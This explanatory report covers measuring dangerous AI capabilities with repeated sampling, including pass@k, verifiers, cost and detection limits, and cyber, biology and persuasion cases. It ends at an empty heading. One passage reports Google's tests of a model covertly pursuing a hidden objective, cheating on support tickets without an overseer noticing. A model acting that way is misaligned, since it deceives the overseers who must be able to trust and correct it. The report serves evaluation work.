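# Reporting dangerous-capability evaluations that use repeated sampling and external verifiers

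## What is a repeated-sampling evaluation with a verifier?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help someone cause serious harm, such as break into a well-protected computer system. In a repeated-sampling evaluation, the evaluator gives the model many attempts at each task. Each attempt is a complete, independent run from the same starting state. The verifier is whatever the model's user would have for finding a successful attempt, if there is one, such as a program's response, a laboratory test or an expert's opinion. A good verifier can make a hundred attempts very useful to someone who would otherwise gain almost nothing from them.

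The score on such a test is meaningful only relative to a particular actor, because a novice and a state laboratory can get very different results from the same model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno asks how much closer a capability moves a particular actor toward a specified harmful outcome, given the tools that actor already has.

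AI companies use these results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold it requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release. Both rules recently mattered for a model called Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests the company concluded, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that the model does meet the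 threshold, the first of its models to do so. (The framework may not keep its present wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a revision is under way.)

The "cannot rule out" standard is demanding because, to rule out a capability, an evaluator has to know what a patient actor could get from the model over many tries, which one try per task doesn't show.

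### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

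In practice some variation remains, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of it to the load on the server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on how many requests other customers are sending at the time.

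Small differences like these grow when the model is an agent, meaning that it works through a long task with tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks in the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, for a total of 60,000 runs. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Single-pass benchmark scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten passes with the same configuration.

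Temperature 0 did not remove this spread, and it lowered one model's score. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same scaffold. Devstral-2 showed no significant difference. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get more consistent results may therefore also reduce the capability the model shows.

### One success, or success every time

The simplest measure is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks in the test. Repeated sampling uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, also averaged over tasks. Some papers call this coverage. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted pass@k from earlier work on translating pseudocode and used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs.

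For one task the formula is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, each fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence, for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) describes computing pass@k for each task and then averaging the results. The order of these steps can change the result considerably. Chen and colleagues show three sample problems on which Codex succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With ten attempts, the formula gives nearly 100%, 84% and 5%, which average to 63%. Averaging the three probabilities first (36%) and then applying the formula would give 99%. In a real test, nobody knows p, the probability of success per attempt, so the evaluator has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts.

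*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the model as it stands, and neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after further training. It therefore does not cover misuse by someone who can retrain the model.

The opposite measure is the probability that all k attempts succeed, usually written pass^k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench* for customer-service agents, where a company needs every customer to get the same correct treatment. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds on all three of three attempts about 42% of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that real agents often deviate from p^k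 because their runs are not fully independent.

The two measures can give nearly opposite results for the same model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, the highest figure of any model tested, but succeeded on all 20 attempts on only 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.31% and succeeded on all 20 attempts on 46.89% of the tasks. A company choosing an agent for back-office work should prefer Astra. For a dangerous capability, Kimi-K3's pattern is more worrying, because an actor who can retry freely and recognize success may need the model to succeed only once.

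### A 2% task, attempted a hundred times

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability 2%, and an actor runs it 100 times. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so pass@100, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 87%. On average, two of the 100 attempts are correct.

Suppose the actor can't tell which attempts are correct and picks one at random. The chance that it is correct is still 2%. Running the model 99 more times doesn't improve that chance, because each attempt is as likely to be correct as a single attempt would have been. An actor with a perfect verifier, one that accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong one, has an 87% chance of ending up with a correct attempt. A real actor's chance falls between 2% and 87%, depending on the verifier.

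In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) expresses verified success, the probability that the attempt finally selected is correct, as the product of two factors. The first is the probability that a correct attempt exists, and the second is the probability that the actor selects a correct attempt given that one exists. For the random picker above, the first factor is 87% and the second is about 2.3%, so verified success is 2%. More attempts raise the first factor but have no reliable effect on the second.

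Measured cases show the same gap. Chen and colleagues had Codex-S, a further-trained version of Codex, write 100 solutions to each of 164 programming problems. They then chose one solution per problem, first by taking the one whose tokens the model had given the highest average probability, which requires no knowledge of the right answer, and then by taking one that passed the problem's tests. Iyengar's figures come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, where the selection without outside knowledge was a majority vote among the answers.

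| Case | One attempt | Selection without the grader's knowledge | At least one correct attempt exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2% task, 100 attempts | 2% | 2% (random pick) | 87% |
| Codex-S, 100 attempts (Chen and colleagues) | 37.7% | 44.5% (highest average probability) | 77.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, many attempts (Iyengar) | 27% | about 43% (majority vote) | 98% |

In both measured cases, the weak selection rule closes less than a quarter of the gap. A selection rule can also score below the left-hand column. When Chen and colleagues ranked solutions by total probability instead of average probability, the result could be slightly worse than a random pick.

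### The user's verifier and the evaluator's grader

Any evaluation also has a second checker, the grader, which the evaluator uses to decide whether an attempt counts as a success in the reported score. Anthropic uses the word "grader" in this sense. The literature often uses the same name for both checkers. *ReliabilityBench*, for example, calls its grader a "goal verifier". In this report, "verifier" refers only to the checker a user has in the real world, outside the test.

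A grader can use information that no user would have. τ-bench, for instance, compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of each conversation with a record, prepared in advance, of what it should contain. This makes scoring fast and objective, but a real airline has no such record for its future conversations with customers.

To compute pass@k, the evaluator runs k attempts, applies the grader to each, and counts the task as solved if any attempt passes. Nobody has to choose one attempt and act on it. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the measure to code generation, describe pass@k as the best of k samples, chosen by "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". They contrast this with an autocomplete tool, whose user has no tests and wants to see a single suggestion. Reading pass@k as a user's success rate therefore assumes that the user has the grader and can run it k times.

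For some tasks, it is fair to assume that the user can recognize a successful attempt. An attacker trying to get into a computer system can see whether an attempt worked as easily as the evaluator can. For other tasks, the assumption is plainly wrong. If experts have written a set of questions with an answer key, a novice who collects a hundred conflicting answers has neither the key nor the knowledge to pick the right one. A pass@100 of 87% would be a fair estimate of the attacker's chance of success but could overstate the novice's forty-fold.

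In other cases, the user can check more than the evaluator can. A well-equipped laboratory can test a design, but an evaluator can often only grade the written version because, as CSIS observes, safe tests cannot fully reproduce an advanced laboratory. Grading text and running a physical test can lead to quite different conclusions. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with non-experts using the internet alone. It also cites a separate trial in which 153 participants worked in an actual laboratory, and models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed the work.

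An experiment can keep the verifier and the grader separate. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of two programming benchmarks as the verifier, to select solutions, and a much larger set of hidden tests as the grader, to check whether those solutions were correct. Some weren't, and they note that they would have missed these errors if they had used the original tests for both roles.

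### Kinds of verifier

What a user can check varies a great deal from one field to another.

- A program's response. Anthropic's example is a flight-booking agent. Its last message may read "Your flight has been booked", but a look in the database settles whether the reservation exists.
- A proof checker, which is a program that confirms that each step of a formal mathematical proof follows from the ones before. If it accepts a proof, the proof is correct, so Stroebl and colleagues treat it as an oracle.
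- Unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. The 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote have 7.7 tests each on average, which leaves room for a wrong program to pass.
- A model judge, where another AI model reads the attempt and gives a verdict. Stroebl and colleagues' survey includes a travel-planning system in which critic agents check each itinerary against a list of constraints.
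- A laboratory test. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesized and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that were viable.
- A human expert, for example a specialist who reviews a long research report. Anthropic rates expert review as the gold standard for quality and also as slow and expensive, and notes that experts may disagree about whether such a report is comprehensive.

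These checks differ in the time and resources they require as much as in their accuracy. A hundred database queries take moments, while a hundred laboratory tests take money, equipment and trained staff. The bacteriophage researchers filtered their thousands of candidates by computer before they synthesized any. If the actor with the 2% task has a perfect test but can pay for only ten runs of it, the chance of finding a correct attempt is 18%, however many more attempts the model produces. An actor's attempt budget therefore has to include the cost of checking each attempt as well as generating it.

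Verifiers also differ in their output. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each attempt on its own against a standard of correctness, from ranking, which picks the best attempt in a group. They admit that the boundary is blurry and that people often call rankers verifiers too. Unit tests and proof checkers accept or reject each attempt, while the average-probability rule that Chen and colleagues tried ranks attempts.

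Accept-or-reject verifiers and rankers differ most clearly when every attempt is wrong, which happens 13% of the time with the 2% task. A perfect accept-or-reject verifier then returns nothing, so the actor knows to keep going or give up. A ranker returns the wrong attempt it ranks highest, with no indication that it is wrong. An accept-or-reject verifier also lets the actor stop at the first success, which takes 50 attempts on average for the 2% task, while a ranker needs a whole group of attempts before it can choose. Majority voting, which Iyengar counts among the verifiers in practical use, only counts how often each answer appears. It is nearly useless for a 2% task because the right answer appears about twice in a hundred attempts, and any more common mistake outvotes it.

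## When does one success in many attempts show a dangerous capability?

Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task 49 times and succeeds on the fiftieth attempt. There are two arguments for counting this as a dangerous capability, and they rely on different facts.

One is the retry argument. An actor can run the model fifty times, notice which attempt worked and use it. This requires a verifier.

The other, the improvement argument, is that a model that succeeds once in a while may already have most of the skill it needs, so better elicitation (the prompting, tools, software and training that bring out what a model can do) could make it succeed most of the time. Users of the improved model need no verifier, because nearly any attempt will work. Whoever improves the model must tell good attempts from bad ones, but can do that on practice tasks with known answers.

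### The improvement argument

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic rule that would have given a model ten tries at a task and counted the task as passed if at least one try succeeded. Anthropic's reason was that "a model passing a task 10% of the time can likely be easily improved" until it succeeds far more often. This reasoning applies even when the user is a novice who cannot recognize a correct answer, provided that somebody improves the model first.

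Requiring at least one success in ten tries is a rough test for a 10% success rate. If the tries are independent, a model with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 65% chance of passing (1 − 0.9^10), so it fails the test about a third of the time. A model with a true rate of 5% still passes 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% passes 97% of the time.

Better elicitation can turn occasional success into frequent success. Stein-Perlman describes cyber tests on which Meta's model scored poorly until other researchers repeated them with better elicitation. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%. In another of his examples, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for its model Sonnet 3.6 on some AI research tasks where METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had measured 0.51, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman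 calls his examples cherry-picked, and they show only how large the gap can get, not how often a 10% success rate becomes a 90% one.

Whether one success in ten attempts shows a dangerous capability probably depends on why the other nine fail. Some failures have little to do with skill. The software may cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse, give up with most of its budget unused, or put a correct answer in the wrong format. These problems are fairly easy to fix, and the fix usually carries over to other tasks. If the model instead misunderstands a difficult technical concept, or loses track of what it found an hour ago, there may be no obvious fix.

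The successful attempt needs the same scrutiny, since it may have been a lucky guess. A model that picks at random among ten answers is right 10% of the time but has no skill to improve. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of models, describes a success that looks like real skill. One task was to build a language model without basic operations such as division, which rules out the usual designs. In one attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a little-used alternative design in the research literature that it could borrow ideas from. A model is unlikely to find that approach by chance, and a user who has seen it once could suggest it in the next prompt.

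An evaluator can also test the improvement argument by spending a few weeks on better prompts, tools and training and then measuring pass@1 again. If it has risen from 10% to 60%, the evaluator no longer needs the argument. If it hasn't risen, the argument is weaker, though a more skilled team might still succeed. Until someone has tried, a rare success is best treated as a warning about what the model could soon do. Google's safety framework allows for such warnings by setting alert thresholds well below its "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without further safeguards.

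### Four tests for the retry argument

The retry argument depends on the actor's situation, so the evaluator has to answer four questions about it:

1. Can the actor recognize success?
2. What do an attempt and its check cost?
3. Do failures have consequences, such as detection or used-up materials?
4. Can the actor restore the starting state and try again?

**Recognizing success.** If the actor can't tell which attempts succeeded, the other three tests hardly matter. The check also has to come early enough. Someone who can check a plan only by carrying it out has a verifier, but each use takes as many resources and carries as much risk as a real attempt.

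An actor who has a perfect verifier and stops at the first success needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds. If each attempt costs c and each check costs v, the average total cost is (c + v)/p. For the earlier task, which the model solves 2% of the time, $4 attempts with free checks would cost $200 on average. If each check is a $400 laboratory test, the average rises to $20,200, and a cheaper model would hardly reduce it.

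These sums matter because Google defines several of its critical levels by cost. For example, a model reaches Cyber Uplift 1 if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more. A model that needs a thousand paid attempts per success might not meet that definition, even if its pass@1000 is high.

**Consequences of failure.** Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the whole campaign, perhaps because a defender notices the actor and shuts them out. The chance of success within k attempts is then:

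p × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

Here r is the probability that an attempt fails and the actor can still continue. For the 2% task and 100 attempts, the results are:

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 87% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |

Only the top row shows pass@100. If each failure has a 10% chance of stopping the actor, the chance of success levels off at about 17% after roughly 30 attempts.

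An evaluator can usually restore a test environment to its starting state with one command, but a real actor may find that the target has changed since the last attempt.

On the other hand, an actor who can save progress may do much better than a pass@k score based only on complete runs would indicate. If a project has five stages that each work half the time, a complete run succeeds 3% of the time, and five complete runs give a 15% chance of at least one success. If the actor can check each stage and try it up to five times before moving on, the chance of finishing is 85%, with no more work.

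### Cyber tasks

The standard cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. Whoever has the flag knows that the attempt worked. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 10 to 50 attempts at each challenge, depending on the set, and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a benchmark of key skills for cyberattacks, the model solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium ones and 6 of 12 hard ones, which Google rates at the level of an experienced professional.

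Google summarizes its cyber results by saying that the model "cannot consistently complete roughly half" of the medium and hard challenges. The word "consistently" doesn't fit this scoring rule, because on the key-skills benchmark the model failed every attempt at half of these challenges and may have succeeded only once at some of the others. Part of the improvement over older models could come from extra attempts, since Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30 to 50 attempts at each key-skills challenge and the other models got 10 to 30.

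One captured flag should count when an actor can do the work in private, such as looking for flaws in a copy of a program. The actor can see whether an attempt worked, each attempt takes few resources, nobody notices the failures, and a fresh copy restores the starting state. Pass@k fits this kind of work well, with k set by the attempt budget.

A live, defended network is different. Stein-Perlman quotes Anthropic arguing, about one group of its own challenges, that a model probably needs consistent success before it can help meaningfully with cyber operations, partly because real systems "resist repeated intrusion attempts". This is a good objection to counting one success in fifty against a target that watches for intruders, and the table above shows how quickly even a modest risk of detection reduces the actor's chances. The objection is weaker if the actor doesn't care which organization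 they break into, since each new target gives them another try, and it barely applies to the private part of the work.

### AI research tasks with a visible score

Companies also test whether a model could automate AI research, because that might speed up AI development beyond what their safeguards can handle. RE-Bench, a benchmark from METR, has seven research tasks that each take a human practitioner several hours. In one, the model has to make a training program run faster without changing the result. The model can see its score on most of the tasks, so it's easy to tell which of several attempts scored highest.

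Google DeepMind has scored Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench under two rules. According to Stein-Perlman, it first gave the model one attempt per task and reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. The May 9 update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) supports the second figure, giving an average score of 0.73 and noting that Google had recalculated it using METR's method. The first figure rests on Stein-Perlman's account, because the original card of April 16 contains no RE-Bench score. But a sentence in the May update still puts the model's average at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, which fits 0.15 much better than 0.73. Google seems to have changed the table and left the old text in place.

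Both figures use the same scale. A score of 0 means the model did no better than the poor solution it started with, and 1 means it matched a good reference solution written by the task's human author. Scores can exceed 1.

Under the one-attempt rule, the score reflects what a typical run achieves. METR's method starts from a fixed 32 hours of working time per task, which the user can divide among runs. According to its technical report, Google divided this time into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google made 64 of the short runs, repeatedly drew random samples of 43, and took the best score in each sample. It did the same for the long runs, drawing samples of 16 from 24.

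The two rules can give very different scores for the same model. Suppose a model scores 1 on a tenth of its runs and 0 on the rest. Its average score is 0.10, but its average best-of-16 score is 0.81, because there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 runs scores 1. With 43 runs, the average best score is 0.99.

For tasks like these, I think the higher number is fairer, because a research team that wants a faster program will keep the fastest version and discard the others. The report should give that reason rather than rely on preference. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that people in the real world often get many attempts or can easily pick the best of several outputs, and he criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks.

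His argument works only where people can pick the best output, and Google's scoring is consistent with that limit. In one RE-Bench task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the model can't see its score, so it could not have picked out its best run. Google therefore used the average over all runs for that task. A good general rule for evaluators is to give the model credit for selection only where the user could have made it. Much real research is more like the Scaling Law Experiment. A team choosing between ten proposals for a research direction has no score to consult, and reading all ten takes an expert's time.

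Taking the maximum also makes the score depend on a single run, so if the model cheated in that run, the score is invalid. Google checked how its best RE-Bench run had achieved its score and found a plausible approach and no obvious exploit.

The change in score did not change Google's verdict. The May card still argues from the model's "poor median performance" relative to experts that it probably can't speed up research much. That argument is about typical runs, so it doesn't address concerns about the best ones. The technical report, which Google first published on June 17 and which also covers later versions of the model, makes a better argument. It reports that the best runs scored between 50% and 125% of what the best human-written solutions scored. It then explains that Google had set its alert threshold above human performance because RE-Bench tasks are short, need little context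 and should be unusually easy for AI systems. One can disagree with that threshold, but the argument, like the score, is now about the best runs.

### Biology

The bacteriophage project that CSIS describes is a published, harmless example from biology. Of the nearly 300 designs tested, 16 were viable, a success rate of a little over 5%.

Each design in this set has about a 5% chance of working, and someone without a laboratory can't find out which ones work. A laboratory that can test 20 of them has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that works. A failed test uses up materials and staff time but doesn't prevent the laboratory from running the next one, so the relevant k is the number of designs it can afford to test. The 5% rate applies to designs that the researchers had already filtered by computer, so an actor who can't do that filtering should expect a lower rate.

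Most biology evaluations grade written answers instead. Google ran each of its multiple-choice benchmarks 100 times with the answer options shuffled, and reported the average share of correct answers. This average is pass@1, which suits someone who can't check the answers. Counting a question as solved if any run got it right would make no sense here, because a random guesser has a 94% chance of getting a four-option question right at least once in ten tries.

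Google uses a stricter standard in its overall judgment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. It concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the critical level because the model doesn't yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through the key bottleneck stages. Consistency is a sensible requirement if the user is a novice who can't check the model's answers. Inconsistent help may be enough for a trained team with a laboratory, because the team can repeat a failed stage. Google's definition of the level refers to a "low-resourced actor", which more naturally suggests the novice, but such an actor might still be able to run a few simple tests. Stein-Perlman complains that Google doesn't disclose what result would change its mind. Google could answer part of this complaint by stating which checks it assumes the actor can make.

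### Persuasion and deception

Repeated attempts to persuade one person, such as an official, are not independent, because the person remembers earlier attempts and a clumsy message may put them on guard. The actor can't undo the effects of a failed attempt, so pass@1 is close to the right measure.

In a mass fraud, by contrast, the number of victims matters most. The actor knows that an attempt has worked when the money arrives, a message costs almost nothing, and failing with one recipient has little effect on the next attempt. If each message succeeds with probability p, then n messages produce n × p victims on average. At a success rate of 0.1%, a million messages would produce about a thousand victims. The chance of at least one success is already above 99% after 5,000 messages, so it is nearly the same for a small fraud as for a huge one.

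Political persuasion is harder to classify because the actor usually can't see whether a reader has changed their mind. But a campaign with some money could test several messages on a sample of people and send out the one that did best. In that case, an evaluator should measure the best message such a test would find.

Sometimes the model itself is the actor. Google tests whether its models can pursue a hidden objective without raising suspicion, for example by cheating to resolve more customer-support tickets without an overseer noticing. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 44% of the time on one challenge and about 35% on another. A model that gets caught may not get a second chance, so the success rate per attempt is more informative than whether one of 50 attempts succeeded. However, a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. A single undetected success could then matter, although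 catching one copy could also expose the problem in all the others.

### Choosing the measure

Pass@k overstates what an actor can do without a verifier, while pass@1 understates what an actor can do with a good one. If Stein-Perlman's figure is right, Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-attempt score on RE-Bench was about one-fifth of what it could achieve with 32 hours per task.

| Threat | Can the actor recognize success? | Main limit on retrying | Measure that fits |
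|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in a private copy of a program | Yes | Cost of running the model | pass@k |
| Breaking into a defended network | Yes | Detection | Success within k attempts, allowing for detection |
| AI research with a visible score | Yes | Working time | Best score within a time budget |
| AI research without a score | Only with expert review | Experts' time | Average score, or the result after a realistic review |
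| Biology, with a laboratory | Yes, by testing | Cost of tests and materials | pass@k, with k the number of affordable tests |
| Biology, without a laboratory | No | No way to select | pass@1 |
| Persuading one particular person | Partly | The person remembers | pass@1 |
| Mass fraud | Yes | Few limits | Expected number of successes |
| Deception by the model itself | Partly | Detection | Success rate per attempt |

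The fits are approximate, and the rows with "yes" assume a verifier that makes few mistakes.

Pass@k should not be used everywhere, even if overstating a danger is safer than missing one. With enough attempts, random guessing passes any multiple-choice test, and a company that gets an alarm from every model will soon ignore the alarms. Where the actor has no verifier, the improvement argument is still a reason to follow up on a rare success, and the right way to do so is to try to make the success frequent.

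## How does success grow with the number of attempts?

An actor with a larger budget can give a model more attempts at a task or let each attempt run longer. On cyber tasks, the clearest public evidence is about longer attempts and comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular. Each ran recent models on some of its private cyber tasks with unusually generous limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one step in which the agent acts and sees the result. Because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, AISI also provided a tool that compresses the history of a long run.

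AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the token budgets that evaluators usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is between four and five doublings, so each adds five or six points, and the next five or six points would take another 50 million tokens.

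Individual attempts are still cheap with a limit of 50 million tokens. AISI paid about $10 per run on average, and always less than $60. Evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several runs of each.

AISI warns that its results cover only cyber tasks, that it can't say exactly how much of the gain comes from the model rather than the surrounding software, and that it made too few runs to measure success rates precisely. The gain from a larger token budget does vary between fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that nearly doubling the budget on a software benchmark, from 16 million to 30 million tokens, added only 0.3 points. On very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, although they used only 12 problems and the spread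 was nearly as large as the gain.

### "The Last Ones"

AISI has also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in three of the ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

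In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the same model. It completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

These simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. AISI says they have no active defenders, lack common security tools, and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alert. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The lack of defenders matters a great deal for retries because a failed attempt at "The Last Ones" never stops the next one.

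The budget may also have been too small for some models. In April, Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected more beyond that. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint levelled off before the token limit, after completing many but not all of the steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, also levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability. The other three models were still improving. On 71 shorter capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. If a model is still improving when it reaches the token limit, its score is only a lower bound on what an actor with a larger budget could get.

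Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to accept such a bound. To compare old and new models fairly, AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens when it measures trends, and it acknowledges that this understates what the best models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and it also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed.

### More attempts or longer ones

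With 50 million tokens, an actor can make one long attempt or five attempts of 10 million tokens each. If a task needs 30 million tokens of work, no number of short attempts will finish it. If the model tends to make a fatal mistake early, a long attempt mostly wastes tokens and a fresh start is better.

Irregular proposes measuring this trade-off by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. When the token limit on each attempt is very low, almost no attempts succeed, so each success is expensive. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success at first, but the cost rises again once the extra tokens go mainly to runs that will fail anyway. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on difficult tasks. A sensible actor would set the limit near the point where the cost per success is lowest and spend the remaining money on more attempts,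 so an evaluator needs to find that point before choosing a realistic k.

McFadyen and colleagues compared the two ways of using a fixed budget by reanalysing their recorded runs. Several shorter attempts helped most on questions that a model answers from knowledge and reasoning alone, and least on tasks where the environment keeps changing as the model acts, such as a software project. The comparison left out the cyber tasks, but a network attack is clearly of the second type.

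A long attempt can also include more than one submission. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. In one condition, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission raised the share of solved questions by 25.2 percentage points with correctness feedback and by 9.3 without it. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

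Even the smaller gains may overstate what a user would get, because a question counted as solved if any submission was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The larger gains also require someone who can tell the model when it is wrong.

Retries that learn from failure also break the formula for pass@k, which assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the tries have different chances, the probability of at least one success becomes:

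1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Here p₂ is the chance that the second try succeeds given that the first failed, and so on. Suppose a model starts at 2% and gains two percentage points from each failure, reaching 20% on the tenth try. Its chance of at least one success is 69%, while ten independent attempts at 2% give 18%. The chance of success can also fall after each failure, if the model keeps returning to a wrong idea. An evaluator who has measured only independent attempts can't tell which will happen, so if the real actor would tell the model what went wrong, the evaluator should too.

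### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Suppose a model makes n independent attempts at a task and c succeed. The obvious estimate of pass@k substitutes the observed success rate, c/n, for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. This estimate is too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

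Chen and colleagues, who tested Codex, used an estimator without this bias:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts (k = 5) is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Calculating it directly from the 30% success rate, as 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83%.

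"Unbiased" means that the estimate would be right on average if AISI repeated the whole experiment many times. It doesn't mean that this particular estimate is close. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% interval for the chance of success on one attempt runs from 7% to 65%. At 7%, pass@5 is 29%. At 65%, it is over 99%. The ten attempts show that the model can do the task, but they hardly narrow down how reliably an actor with five attempts would succeed. (An interval for one value of k also doesn't cover the whole curve at once.)

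The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 26% to 88% for its single-attempt success rate. The unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because with only four failures, any five of the ten attempts include a success. But if the true single-attempt rate were at the lower end of the interval, pass@5 would be 78%. The two checkpoints may not differ on this task. If both had a true success rate of about 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time. AISI's case that the newer checkpoint is more capable looks stronger when "Cooling Tower" is included.

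The estimator also works only if k is no larger than n, so ten attempts can't give a pass@100. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) takes this limit as its starting point. Near the limit the estimator is crude, since at k = n it can only return 0% or 100%. To estimate pass@k for k larger than n, the evaluator has to assume something about attempts that nobody made.

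### When tasks differ in difficulty

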